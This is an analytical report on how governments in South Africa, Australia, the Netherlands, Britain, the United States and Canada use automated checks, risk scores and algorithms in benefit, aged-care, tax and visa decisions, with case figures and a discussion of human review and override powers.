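South Africa's case concerns people refused a grant when they applied, rather than people told to repay benefits. The government introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 (about US$23) a month. Regulations of April 2022 allowed only online applications and often treated the results of automated checks as final, according to legal scholar Mark Gaffley's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026).

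The system checked applicants' income against government databases and their bank accounts. One test was whether any money had come in. But a deposit might be a loan, or money received on someone else's behalf. Suppose a man with no income receives R500 from his cousin to buy school shoes for the cousin's daughter. The bank's record is accurate and the computer reads it correctly, but the R500 is not income.

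The number of people receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. The government estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group. Wrongful refusals may not explain all of the fall, since some people may never have applied because they had no phone or internet access, and others' circumstances may have improved. But a gap of more than 12 million between the target group and the recipients should have led the government to check whether its tests were working.

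The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, a civil society movement, took the government to court in July 2023. They argued that the regulations irrationally and unfairly denied help to millions of people legally entitled to it. In January 2025 the High Court agreed and declared several of the regulations unconstitutional and invalid, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. It also found that online-only applications affected the rights to equality and social security.

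The government appealed. As of 24 August 2026, the Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the case the next day, according to the institute's notice. Wits University's account does not describe the ruling as a ban on automated decisions. Gaffley argues that such decisions are not inherently unlawful, but that governments need to monitor whether they meet constitutional requirements.

### Appealing without new evidence

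Applicants could appeal a refusal, but again only online. The organisations that brought the case complained that applicants could not submit new evidence on appeal. If so, the man who received R500 could not have submitted a message from his cousin or a receipt from the shoe shop. Even a conscientious official reviewing the same bank record would find the same deposit.

Such an appeal can still correct errors such as the system reading another person's account, but it cannot correct a mistaken inference from an accurate record, because the file lacks the fact that would change the result.

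Asking applicants about a deposit before refusing them would be cheaper than having an official review every case. Ten million refusals at five minutes each would occupy about 630 officers, working six hours a day, for a year of 220 working days. If the agency repeated the checks every month, it could need many times that number. A short question such as "Was this money yours to spend?" would let officers concentrate on people who answered no. But Michigan's questionnaire shows that the agency has to explain what it suspects when it asks, and that nobody should lose a benefit merely for failing to answer.

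### Finding out which part of review has failed

Michigan's interim figures suggest how much different repairs might achieve. Among the reversed findings with staff involvement, about 1,030 (15%) changed because the agency contacted the claimant and learned something new, while 4,950 depended on averaging. In this group, dropping the unlawful averaging rule would have prevented nearly five times as many wrong findings as contacting those claimants earlier. The proportions would differ elsewhere. In South Africa, letting applicants explain a deposit might matter more, at least while the rule counted every deposit as income unless someone proved otherwise.

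Before launch, an agency could test its whole process on the Australian worker's file, including his 26 fortnights and his payslips. If the debt takes effect before anyone opens the file, the agency needs a break point. If an officer reads the payslips but still approves the debt because the manual says to average, adding officers will not help, and the agency's lawyers should examine the manual. If an appeal official agrees that the debt looks wrong but cannot receive the payslips, the agency has to change what an appeal can consider.

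## Aged-care assessments in Australia that assessors could not overrule

Since November 2025, older Australians who apply for government-funded care have met a trained assessor who asks about their health and daily life. Most people caught up in Robodebt never had such a meeting. After the aged-care assessment, however, a computer sets the funding level, and the assessor cannot change it.

The assessor records the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT), a digital questionnaire. One algorithm turns the answers into a funding level. For Support at Home, which pays for care in people's own homes, a second algorithm sets a priority category (EconoTimes, *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions*, 2026). The health department says this is a rule-based process set out in the Aged Care Rules 2025, not AI (HelloCare, 2025).

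Support at Home has eight levels, worth A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts the effect of a one-level mistake at A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year, or roughly A$100 to A$385 a week.

### From the interview to the funding level

Suppose a woman of 82 with Parkinson's disease applies for help at home. An assessor visits or telephones her, but over the phone the assessor can't see her get out of a chair. An official told a Senate committee that about 24% of IAT assessments take place by phone, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*.

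The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care Assessor Portal User Guide 6* (2026) describes the next step. The assessor records how well she can get to places beyond walking distance by choosing one of three answers: without help, with some help, or completely unable. On most days she can go with her daughter, but on bad days she can't leave the house, and the assessor still has to choose one answer. Some answers open further questions. For example, if she has urinary incontinence and is willing to answer more about it, a separate scale appears and the software adds up her score. An assessor without clinical qualifications can complete certain questions only with a clinical supervisor's involvement, and has to name the supervisor on the form.

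The assessor can finalise the form once every compulsory question has an answer. After that, the assessor can edit it only if the assessment delegate, who approves services, sends it back. According to SocialMag's *Aide à domicile* (2026), the assessor still prepares the support plan and some services need a person's approval, but only within the limits set by the computer's result. Neither the assessor nor the delegate can change the funding level, so neither carries out human review of it.

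Sending the form back helps if the assessor ticked the wrong box, but not if every answer is accurate and the level is still too low. An assessor who thought the woman needed more care might then be tempted to change "with some help" to "completely unable", which is true on her bad days. Preventing assessors from changing the result gives them a reason to adjust the answers instead, which is harder to detect and makes the records less useful for testing the algorithm. Letting assessors override the result with a written reason would leave the original answers intact.

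The woman can ask for a reconsideration, and the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Aged Care Assessment Manual* (2026) lists options for further review. But applicants often don't know how the scoring led to their level, so she may not know which answer to dispute.

### How assessors lost the override

The department originally planned to let assessors change the IAT's results. Its May 2025 staff guide said they could accept or adjust them, and the software had buttons for doing so, HelloCare reported. The department removed the function before the tool went live. Lynda Henderson, one of the tool's designers, said she felt "fury" that it had become a prescriptive algorithm.

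In *Senate Speech*, Scarr (2026) pointed out that the assessors' guide prohibited overrides, but the rule cited in the guide did not mention them. This omission doesn't help assessors much, because an official generally needs a legal power to replace a result that the rules prescribe. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, concluded in October 2026 that the law gave assessors no such power.

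The department's instructions have been inconsistent. Its June 2026 manual removed guidance that told assessors to override the algorithm when recommending transition care for people new to the system. According to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, the Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, concluded that the department had misunderstood important parts of its own legal rules and might still misunderstand them.

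### The case for consistency

The department argues that aged-care money is limited and that a standard method shares it consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument, because if assessors could set funding levels, two people with the same needs might get very different amounts because one had a more generous assessor. The person who got less would probably never find out.

But the algorithm can make only the last step consistent. Two assessors could choose different answers for the woman with Parkinson's, and the algorithm could then give her different results. The quality of the answers also depends on the assessor. The department did not check that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which relays a Guardian report.

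An assessment tool can give consistent results that are still wrong. According to Hindustan Times, the best way to build such a tool is to assess a large number of people, record the care they need, and check whether that care leads to good outcomes. There is no public evidence that the government did this. Instead, experts estimated how much support a person with a given set of answers would need.

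The tool also combines 11 validated tests, each with its own error rate. If each test independently gave 3% of people a wrong score, for example, about 28% of those who took all 11 would have at least one wrong score. Many of those errors would not change the funding level, and some would cancel out, but only testing the whole tool could show how many people end up at the wrong level.

The department cites 22,000 live trials of the questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments from 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman found that the trials and consultations concerned earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. They may show that the questions work in an interview, but not that the current rules convert the answers into the right amount of care.

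The Ombudsman did not measure the algorithm's clinical accuracy either, so nobody outside the department can say how often it is wrong. Whether an override would help depends partly on that error rate. Reviewers like those in the first section's example, who correct 30% of errors and make 2% of correct results wrong, would improve the outcome only if the algorithm misclassified more than 6.25% of people. Assessors who have just spent an hour with someone may do better than those reviewers, but it would be worth measuring. The department could ask assessors to record the level they would have chosen, without changing the result, and have an expert panel decide a random sample of the disagreements.

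### What the requests for review can show

Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that many complaints concern people who received less funding even though their needs had grown. One family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of 10 to 11 months despite considerable needs. Ageing Australia, an industry body, says it has given the government more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. These examples could still be accurate even though its members earn more when their clients receive more funding.

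A drop in funding does not by itself prove a mistake. People who moved from the old home-care packages to Support at Home kept their places without a new assessment, so their earlier level came from a different system. If someone's level later falls while their health gets worse, the new level may be too low, or the old one may have been too high. An independent clinician would have to assess their needs to tell which.

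Requests for formal review have also risen sharply. A Senate inquiry heard of 834, and Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, gives a higher count of 989 since the tool became compulsory, compared with 170 in the whole of 2024–25. By early June the department had finalised 606 of the 989:

| Outcome | Requests | Share of those finalised |
|---|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 | 15% |
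| Decision varied or set aside | 132 | 22% |
| Withdrawn | 215 | 35% |
| No legal standing | 102 | 17% |
| Outcome not given | 65 | 11% |

Without knowing how many assessments assessors have completed since November, nobody can calculate what share of people challenged the result. The 989 requests would be about 1% of the total if there had been 100,000 assessments, or about 0.5% if there had been 200,000.

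Even so, the share almost certainly rose. With at least 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, there was at most one request for every 1,176 assessments. For that rate to stay the same, assessors would have needed to complete more than 1.1 million assessments in about seven months.

Even an accurate request rate would not show how often the results are wrong, because some people with a wrong result never complain, and publicity about the algorithm may have encouraged others with a correct one to do so. The outcomes of the requests are more informative. Of the 224 listed as affirmed, varied or set aside, the department changed the decision in 59%. People who persist with a review probably have stronger cases than average, so this figure does not apply to everyone the tool has assessed. Still, it is high enough to give the department good reason to check decisions that nobody challenged.

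The figures also don't separate wrong answers on the form from accurate answers that led to an unsuitable level. The first problem requires better interviews, and the second requires a different algorithm or an override. The department should publish separate figures for each, along with the number of assessments at each level.

### The Senate's override bill

By February 2026, the independent MP Monique Ryan had asked in Parliament whether the reforms were "robo aged care" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). The Ombudsman announced his investigation in April. The Australian Human Rights Commission called for human oversight, transparency and accessible review (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026).

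In June the opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, brought forward a bill to restore the override. According to its supporting documents, the bill aims to ensure that technology "supports, rather than replaces, professional judgement" (The Weekly SOURCE, 2026). It would let qualified assessors overturn a result that understated someone's needs or priority, require decision notices to explain how the tool was used, and allow anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 to seek a backdated reassessment (Aged Care Insite, *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool*).

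The Senate passed the bill on 2 July (The Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). The governing Labor Party opposed it. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, promised his own mechanism instead (Egan, *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm*, 2026). To become law, the bill must also pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

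The bill has weaknesses. As Aged Care Insite describes it, assessors could raise a result that was too low but not reduce one that was too high. Each increase would also cost money, though perhaps less than the government fears. Moving 5,000 people up one level would cost A$100 million a year, even at A$20,000 each, the largest step between levels. The government underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year, according to a figure cited in Parliament and reported in Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

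Changing someone's priority is different because it moves other people back in the queue. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help on 30 June. The right to reassessment could also lengthen the queue for assessments. The Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* reports that about 113,150 people were waiting for an assessment in October 2025, and that the average wait outside hospitals was 53.5 days.

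The government has preferred to make exceptions for particular groups. In June it announced a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, after the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. This should help them, but people with other illnesses that progress just as fast have to wait for the government to notice the same problem, whereas an assessor with the power to override the tool could act on the first case.

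The government has also announced a review route for complex cases, which is narrower than either the bill or the Ombudsman's proposal:

| Proposal | Who would act | In which cases | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override bill | Qualified assessor | Result understates needs or priority | Passed by the Senate |
| Ombudsman's recommendation | Assessment delegate | Result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests | Noted by the department |
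| Government's review route | Department, after a referral | Exceptional circumstances | Expected in January 2027 |

The assessor has spoken to the applicant, while a delegate works mainly from the file but sees results from many assessors. Letting the assessor propose a different level and the delegate approve it would use what both know and address some of the department's concern about consistency. The government's route may not allow assessors even to propose a level. According to Liao, they can alter the answers they enter, but the algorithm still sets the funding level.

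In November a Senate committee was still urging the government to change the law so that clinicians could override the algorithms. The committee extended its inquiry for a year. The government has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, which is due to report in the first half of 2027.

### Bills that give computers more authority

A bill on Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, would move in the opposite direction by allowing computers to make "evaluative determinations". The scheme is adopting planning tools that generate a person's budget after someone has assessed their needs. Healthed attributes the appeal of such systems to the promise of more consistent, efficient and fair decisions than people make, and reports critics' fear of "robo-planning".

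An evaluative determination requires judgement about matters such as whether a kind of support is reasonable for someone with a particular disability and family. Automating such determinations would go well beyond what the Administrative Review Council thought suitable in 2004. A fixed-rule program can only apply somebody's earlier judgement, converted into points. The aged-care tool uses points based on experts' estimates, so it cannot take account of a fact the experts did not think to score. If Parliament allows computers to evaluate disabled people's needs, it should also let a person who has met the applicant, and any appeal body, substitute a different result.

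New Zealand's Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill also favours more automation in welfare benefit decisions. Those decisions would need the same protection, because someone who loses a benefit may have no other income while waiting for a correction.

### What agencies disclose

The aged-care algorithms came into use without the legal framework for automated decisions that the Robodebt Royal Commission had recommended. The Ombudsman, who called the IAT a "technological black box", found that the health department had not complied with two of the commission's recommendations, one on explaining and publishing the rules and the other on independent auditing.

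Because the system is rule-based, anyone with the complete rules and a finished form should be able to work out the funding level by hand. The department published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, almost a year after the tool became compulsory, but the Ombudsman was not yet sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce results. The department could settle this by publishing a few hundred invented assessments with their correct funding levels, so that experts could check their calculations.

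Many people don't know that a computer was involved. Australia's Information Commissioner reviewed 23 agencies and found that only four disclosed their use of automated decisions. From 10 December 2026 the Privacy Act requires privacy policies to describe the kinds of significant decisions in which computer programs use personal information. This should make automation easier to discover, but a general description would not tell the woman with Parkinson's which of her answers had kept her at a lower level.

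## Tax authorities: Dutch childcare benefits, British child benefit and American audits

In Australian aged care, software makes the final decision on how much help a person gets. Tax authorities more often use it at the start of a case, to choose which claims or returns an official will examine. Although an official still makes the decision, selection has left families in the Netherlands and Britain without money they were entitled to, sometimes for months, before anybody had looked at their evidence.

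### How the Dutch model scored applications

Toeslagen, a branch of the Dutch tax administration, pays parents childcare benefit, which covers part of the cost of nurseries and childminders. About 583,000 households were receiving it in 2020. Toeslagen pays in advance, often before checking the claim, and recovers any excess later. From April 2013 to November 2019 it used a risk model to catch mistakes before they grew into large debts.

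Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, the Dutch data protection authority's 2020 report on Toeslagen's use of nationality, explains how Toeslagen's model scored applications. Staff trained the model on applications that officials had already found to be correct or incorrect. The model compared each new application or change with those examples on a few dozen characteristics, such as the distance between home and nursery, and produced a risk score from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% were below 0.2, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), a letter from the responsible minister to parliament.

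Every month, before making payments, Toeslagen sent the highest-scoring applications to officials. An employee told the regulator that it sent the top 100, while Toeslagen said it checked nearly all applications scoring above 0.8 and some scoring lower. The number checked varied with how many officials were free.

One characteristic was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, and not having it raised the score. Someone with both Dutch and Turkish nationality counted as Dutch, and the model treated a Swede and a Ghanaian alike. Toeslagen included nationality partly because a criminal gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to register in the Netherlands and claimed benefits in their names. Its staff had also found more mistakes in applications from people without Dutch nationality.

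Nationality affects who can claim, but only in combination with residence. A French mother who has registered with a Dutch municipality meets the residence condition, but the model still raised her score. The regulator pointed out that Toeslagen could have used an indicator for the right to claim as a resident, which would have been fairer and more informative. It concluded that Toeslagen had discriminated by nationality, but did not find enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) went further and called the practice racial profiling.

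Amnesty also described a loop in which the model kept directing attention to the same people. This is a danger when officials' findings become training data, because officials find mistakes only in the files they open. But Toeslagen also trained the model on some randomly chosen applications, and the ministry reports that nationality counted for less each year as more correct applications from non-Dutch parents came in. In October 2018 Toeslagen removed nationality from the childcare model because it no longer predicted errors. The training therefore seems to have weakened the bias for nationality, though it took about five years.

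Other characteristics were still associated with vulnerable families. Single parents, families with incomes below €20,000 and people without Dutch nationality were overrepresented among the 1,000 highest scores. The ministry said this was partly because poorer families receive the largest benefits, but it could not rule out bias.

### What the Dutch official saw

The official who received an application was not told why it had been selected. The regulator found that officials could not see which characteristics had produced a score, and the ministry says they did not know the score either. They had to check the application against the legal requirements and ask the parent for documents if something looked wrong.

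Hiding the score prevented officials from deferring to it. But they also had no way to notice that a score depended on nationality or on a wrongly recorded address, and could not tell parents what the doubt was about. Amnesty reports that parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. The tax authority would have done better to withhold the score but give officials the specific fact to check, such as an unusually high number of childcare hours.

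Amnesty says the selected parents had their benefits suspended. According to the ministry, new applicants waited for their first payment, sometimes for several months, while existing recipients kept their old amount and waited only for an increase. If a parent did not send the documents, or Toeslagen failed to record them properly, the official could wrongly reduce the benefit.

### Harm that did not come from the model

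Tens of thousands of Dutch parents faced false accusations of fraud, and the cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The numbers don't support the common view that the algorithm was to blame for every case. At 100 applications a month, officials would have examined about 7,900 childcare applications while the algorithm was in use. They may have examined more in some months, but the total would have to be several times higher to account for every family.

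Much of the damage came from the repayment rules. According to Amnesty, whose account of the harm draws on the parliamentary inquiry *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020), a missing signature or a parent's failure to pay their full contribution could lead to a demand for immediate repayment of a large sum. For example, a mother might receive €9,000 towards a €10,000 nursery bill and pay only €800 of her €1,000 share. Because the benefit and her payment covered 98% of the bill, a proportionate rule would reduce her benefit by 2%, or €180, while an all-or-nothing rule would take back the whole €9,000.

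In both cases the official has correctly found that she underpaid by €200. A more accurate model or a more careful official would only have found more parents like her. The ministry accepts that checks meant to prevent large debts often created them, because the law imposed large debts for small mistakes.

Fraud teams also did harm without using the model. A team set up in 2013 looked for organised fraud, often through childcare businesses, and its members could request lists of applicants. In January 2014 they asked for every Ghanaian who had applied since the start of 2013, and a month later for every Bulgarian who had applied between 1 June 2013 and 1 January 2014. In their notes on the Ghanaian case, they recorded no link between nationality and abuse, and suggested that location explained the pattern better. The regulator found these searches discriminatory too. People chose which nationalities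 to search for, so adding an official to the process would not have protected anyone.

This was hard for outsiders to discover. In July 2017 the tax administration told the regulator that it did not use nationality to select parents for extra checks. Nearly two years later, the head of Toeslagen admitted that this answer was incomplete. The regulator eventually fined the tax administration €2.75 million, according to Nextens, a Dutch tax publisher.

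### Britain's travel records

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Parents who move abroad usually lose the right to it, but HMRC may have no contact with a family between a child's birth and sixteenth birthday. In 2025 it used travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to try to find families who had left. The fullest account of what went wrong is *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), a report by the National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog.

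The records consist mainly of details airlines send before departure, so they show who planned to fly rather than who flew. They also covered only flights, so a family that flew to Spain and came home by ferry appeared never to have returned. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff therefore looked for recent British wages in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax. If a parent was still working in Britain, HMRC left the claim alone.

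When HMRC expanded the scheme in August 2025, it delayed this check until after it had stopped payments. The experienced staff it had planned to use were not available in time, and it considered the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. John-Paul Marks, the head of HMRC, told MPs that the aim was to "streamline the process", according to the BBC's *HMRC's suspension of child benefit payments 'cavalier'*. The Home Office also searched five years of travel instead of the 12 months used in the pilot, and HMRC noticed only after the scheme had begun.

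| Outcome by April 2026 | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by PAYE check before suspension | 527 | 0 |
| Payments suspended | 3,656 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by PAYE check after suspension | 0 | 5,327 |
| Otherwise confirmed eligible | 1,411 | 8,829 |
| Found ineligible | 2,245 | 9,010 |
| Still open | 0 | 628 |

In the first rollout, 14,156 families (59%) lost their payments even though HMRC later accepted that they were eligible or found evidence that they still worked in Britain.

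### How a mistaken match got past the staff

HMRC told the auditors that it did not use automated decision-making, and that a member of staff made each suspension. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions a family who missed their flight because their child had a seizure at the departure gate. A case like theirs would have gone through these steps:

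1. The airline sends the family's details to the Home Office before departure, and nobody removes them when the family goes home.
2. The Home Office finds an outward flight but no return, and reports the mother to HMRC as absent for at least 12 weeks.
3. HMRC removes people who have died, stopped receiving child benefit, work abroad for the government or are already under investigation. She is none of these.
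4. A member of staff opens an enquiry and suspends her payments.
5. HMRC writes to her, asking for proof within a month that she lives in Britain.
6. If she doesn't reply, or her evidence does not satisfy the staff, HMRC ends her benefit.

Before step 4, staff did not have to consult anything that would have contradicted the match. They could consider circumstances such as a request for more time, but the claimant could not ask for more time before she knew about the enquiry. HMRC could have detected some errors without outside evidence. For example, it investigated claims for children born after the parent's supposed absence, which it could have found by comparing two dates.

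The letter then asked for documents that she might not have. HMRC wanted tickets showing when claimants had left and re-entered the country, but a family that never boarded would not have one for the return journey. Anyone who appeared to have gone to a country in the European Economic Area, probably the majority, received an untested 14-page form with 73 questions.

The missing PAYE check explains only part of the harm. HMRC's larger mistake was to stop the money before asking families anything. A simpler check that staff ran afterwards cleared 5,327 families, or 38% of those wrongly suspended. An upfront check might have cleared more, since some of the others had probably proved their eligibility in other ways by then. But even in the pilot, with the full check and experienced staff, 39% of the families whose payments HMRC suspended were eligible. HMRC regarded the pilot as a success because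 its other child benefit checks had a lower hit rate.

The final figures are also uncertain. Families who did not answer lost their benefit, so some eligible people may be among the 9,010. PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026) reports that about 5,600 cases were still open in January 2026 because the claimants had not responded, and that HMRC deemed them to have left the country. But by then HMRC had started letting people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some who had emigrated may have kept their payments.

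### Stopping and restarting the British checks

HMRC had an early warning in the calls it received from claimants, which equalled 4% of active enquiries in the week of 15 September and 13% two weeks later. It kept opening enquiries until the end of October, and more than 14,000 of the 23,794 suspensions came after the week in which calls reached 13%. HMRC was tracking ineligible claims and losses prevented, which would not show that it was suspending the wrong people, and complaints about child benefit as a whole did not rise. A manager told to watch the calls and authorised to halt the scheme could have spared thousands of families a suspension.

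Once HMRC acted, it restored most payments fairly quickly. By mid-November it had reinstated the 5,327 families cleared through PAYE. It also apologised and gave other families four more weeks to reply. It had completed 93% of the enquiries into eligible families by the end of December, leaving about 1,000 still waiting. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with 50 new enquiries a week, compared with 5,240 in the busiest week of October. The PAYE check comes first again, and the travel data include ferries and trains. A separate team initially reviewed how staff had handled every case. Claimants have at least a month to reply before HMRC suspends payments.

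### Who gets audited in the United States

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can audit only a small share of tax returns. For tax year 2014 it audited about 780,000 of more than 148 million, according to the research institute Stanford HAI (2023). It has long used computer scores, based on the results of earlier audits, to estimate how likely an audit is to change a return. Staff then screen the high-scoring returns. The IRS also selects returns that conflict with other records, such as an employer's report of wages.

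In a working paper released in January 2023 and published in 2025 as *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. The IRS does not record taxpayers' race, so they estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from names and neighbourhood, then calculated a range for the gap without assigning anyone a race.

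A simplified example with two equally large groups of taxpayers shows where such a range comes from. In one group, each person has an 80% chance of being Black, and the IRS audits 1.1% of the group. In the other, the chance is 20% and the audit rate is 0.5%.

If race made no difference within either group, the audit rate would be 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.98% for Black taxpayers and 0.62% for everyone else, a gap of 0.36 percentage points. If only race mattered, rates of 1.3% for Black taxpayers and 0.3% for others would produce the same overall rate in each group, and the gap would be one percentage point. The actual gap lies between these two figures if people in the first group are at least as likely to be audited as people of the same race in the second, and if Black taxpayers are at least as likely to be audited as others in the same group.

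*Racial Disparities in IRS Audits*, a post on the tax lawyers' blog Procedurally Taxing, reports that the gap between the audit rates of Black taxpayers and others was 0.81 to 1.24 percentage points in the real data. Combined with the ratios, this implies that the IRS audited between 1.2% and 1.6% of Black taxpayers and between 0.3% and 0.4% of others.

Much of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers through the tax system. Black taxpayers made 21% of these claims but faced 43% of the resulting audits, according to Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places*. Black claimants were therefore about 2.8 times as likely to be audited as non-Black claimants of the same credit, so low income alone cannot explain the difference.

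The researchers also simulated other ways of choosing returns and found that selecting those with the most underreported tax would not lead to higher audit rates for Black taxpayers, whereas trying to minimise audits that find nothing tends to raise them. Suppose one return has a 90% chance of containing a $500 error and another has a 40% chance of containing a $20,000 error. An agency that wants as few fruitless audits as possible chooses the first, although the second is worth $8,000 on average and the first only $450. The first may also take much less time to check. Bipartisan Policy Center's *Efforts to Address Equity and Efficiency in EITC Audits* puts the average audit of a credit claimant at five hours, far less than an audit of somebody with an income above $10 million. The shorter time is a legitimate reason to audit some of these claims, but it doesn't explain the racial gap among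 claimants.

The finding led Democratic lawmakers and academics to press for changes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *Research From Jacob Goldin, Arun Ramesh, Colleagues Fuels Push*. In September 2023 the IRS commissioner, Danny Werfel, told senators that the agency would substantially reduce postal audits of this credit and some others, and would test changes to how it selects returns for audit. That month the IRS also announced audits of 75 of the country's largest partnerships, chosen with the help of AI. Agencies can therefore also use such tools to scrutinise wealthy taxpayers with complicated affairs.

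### Is choosing a case a decision?

A tax authority can argue that selecting someone for review is not a decision, because the official may still find everything in order. Legal systems treat selection differently. Canada counts the launch of a formal investigation into someone's conduct as an administrative decision, while the EU's AI Act generally does not class the selection of taxpayers for audit as high-risk. The SCHUFA judgment treated a score as a decision when a lender relied on it heavily, but that lender was deciding whether to grant the loan, not whether to examine the application more closely.

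A more useful test is what happens to the selected person before anyone examines her evidence. In 2025 a selected British parent lost her whole payment, so the selection and suspension together were plainly a consequential decision. In 2026 the same travel match led only to a letter, which is closer to a step before a decision, although she could still lose the benefit if she did not reply. In the Netherlands the effect depended on the family. A family waiting for an increase might manage, but a new applicant could go months without help towards a nursery bill that was already due. American audits can also delay part of a refund that people on low incomes may need for rent.

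Under this test, GovStack's break point would come before any suspension or delay of payment, and an agency could still send routine questions automatically. But the test misses the unfairness that the American study found. An examiner could justify each audit from the return, while the IRS audited one group far more often than others. No reviewer could see this disparity from a single file, so somebody has to approve the selection rule and compare its results across groups.

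### The cost of disagreeing and the burden of proof

| | Netherlands | Britain, first rollout | United States, postal credit audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the official had | The application, without the score or reason | A travel match, without the PAYE record | The return and any documents the taxpayer sends |
| What the agency valued | Money recovered | Ineligible claims found and losses prevented | Audits that change the return |
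| Who had to prove the case | Parent | Parent | Taxpayer |

These agencies measured success in ways that discouraged officials from disagreeing with a selection, so they did not have to forbid it. Amnesty reports that the Dutch tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of finding them, so clearing a parent added to the cost and recovered nothing. An HMRC employee who let a payment continue added nothing to the losses prevented. An American examiner who accepts a return as filed raises the share of audits that find nothing. Agencies could change this by also setting targets for wrongful suspensions and the time taken to correct them, as the National Audit Office in effect recommends for HMRC.

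In all three countries, the person under suspicion had to produce the evidence. This is reasonable when only that person has it. An American claiming the credit for a child may have to show that the child lived with her for more than half the year, which the IRS can't easily find out. The requirement was much less reasonable in Britain, where HMRC already held wage records that would have cleared thousands of families.

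Asking claimants before suspending their payments would have cost HMRC very little. At 2026–27 rates, a family with two children gets £44.95 a week. Paying all 9,010 ineligible claimants that much for one more month would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the £60 million HMRC estimates it saved, and HMRC could have tried to reclaim the money afterwards.

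## Visa and immigration decisions in the United Kingdom and Canada

Visa offices also use software to rate applications before an official reads them. The rating can determine how long the official spends on an application and whether a manager checks the decision. The United Kingdom sorted visa applications this way from 2015 to 2020, and an inspector published figures on what officials did with applications at each rating.

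### Green, amber and red

In 2015–16 the Home Office processed about 2.9 million applications to enter Britain, more than three quarters of them for visits. Its "streaming tool" rated applications green, amber or red. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a report by the independent inspector of borders and immigration, describes the tool as a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions that led to a colour. Green meant low risk, usually with evidence that the person had complied with the rules before. Amber meant the evidence was thin or evenly balanced. Red meant the person's circumstances seemed to make a refusal more likely.

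The Home Office supplied the tool with data on known abuses, such as visitors breaking the conditions of their visas, and updated it with intelligence and feedback from officers. Staff in the Croydon office recalled that temporarily deleting one question had changed some applications from green to amber.

The role of nationality emerged through a legal challenge by the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit that works on technology and law. They found that the tool used nationality to sort people and that some nationalities appeared to go straight into the high-risk group, according to Digital Freedom Fund (2020). According to Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge*, an account by the charity's own barristers, people with "suspect" nationalities also faced more sceptical scrutiny, longer waits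 and more refusals. Two applicants with the same salary, savings and return ticket could therefore get different risk ratings because of their nationality.

### What a rating did to the officer's day

Managers set daily targets for visit visas based on each application's colour rating. The table shows the targets in Croydon and the outcomes there in January and February 2017. The minutes are based on a seven-hour day.

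| Rating | Target per officer per day | Minutes per application | Applications | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 75 | 5.6 | 13,560 | 3.64% |
| Amber | 35 | 12 | 3,662 | 18.92% |
| Red | 25 | 16.8 | 6,421 | 51.41% |

Amber and red applications also needed what the Home Office called "enrichment", which could include verifying documents, telephoning employers and interviewing sponsors. In Istanbul, officers averaged 137 decisions a day at the peak in November 2016, or just over three minutes per decision.

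Spending longer on doubtful applications is sensible and can help the applicant, because an officer with 17 minutes may find a payslip that an officer with five would miss. But the officer also starts the review knowing that the computer has rated the applicant a risk.

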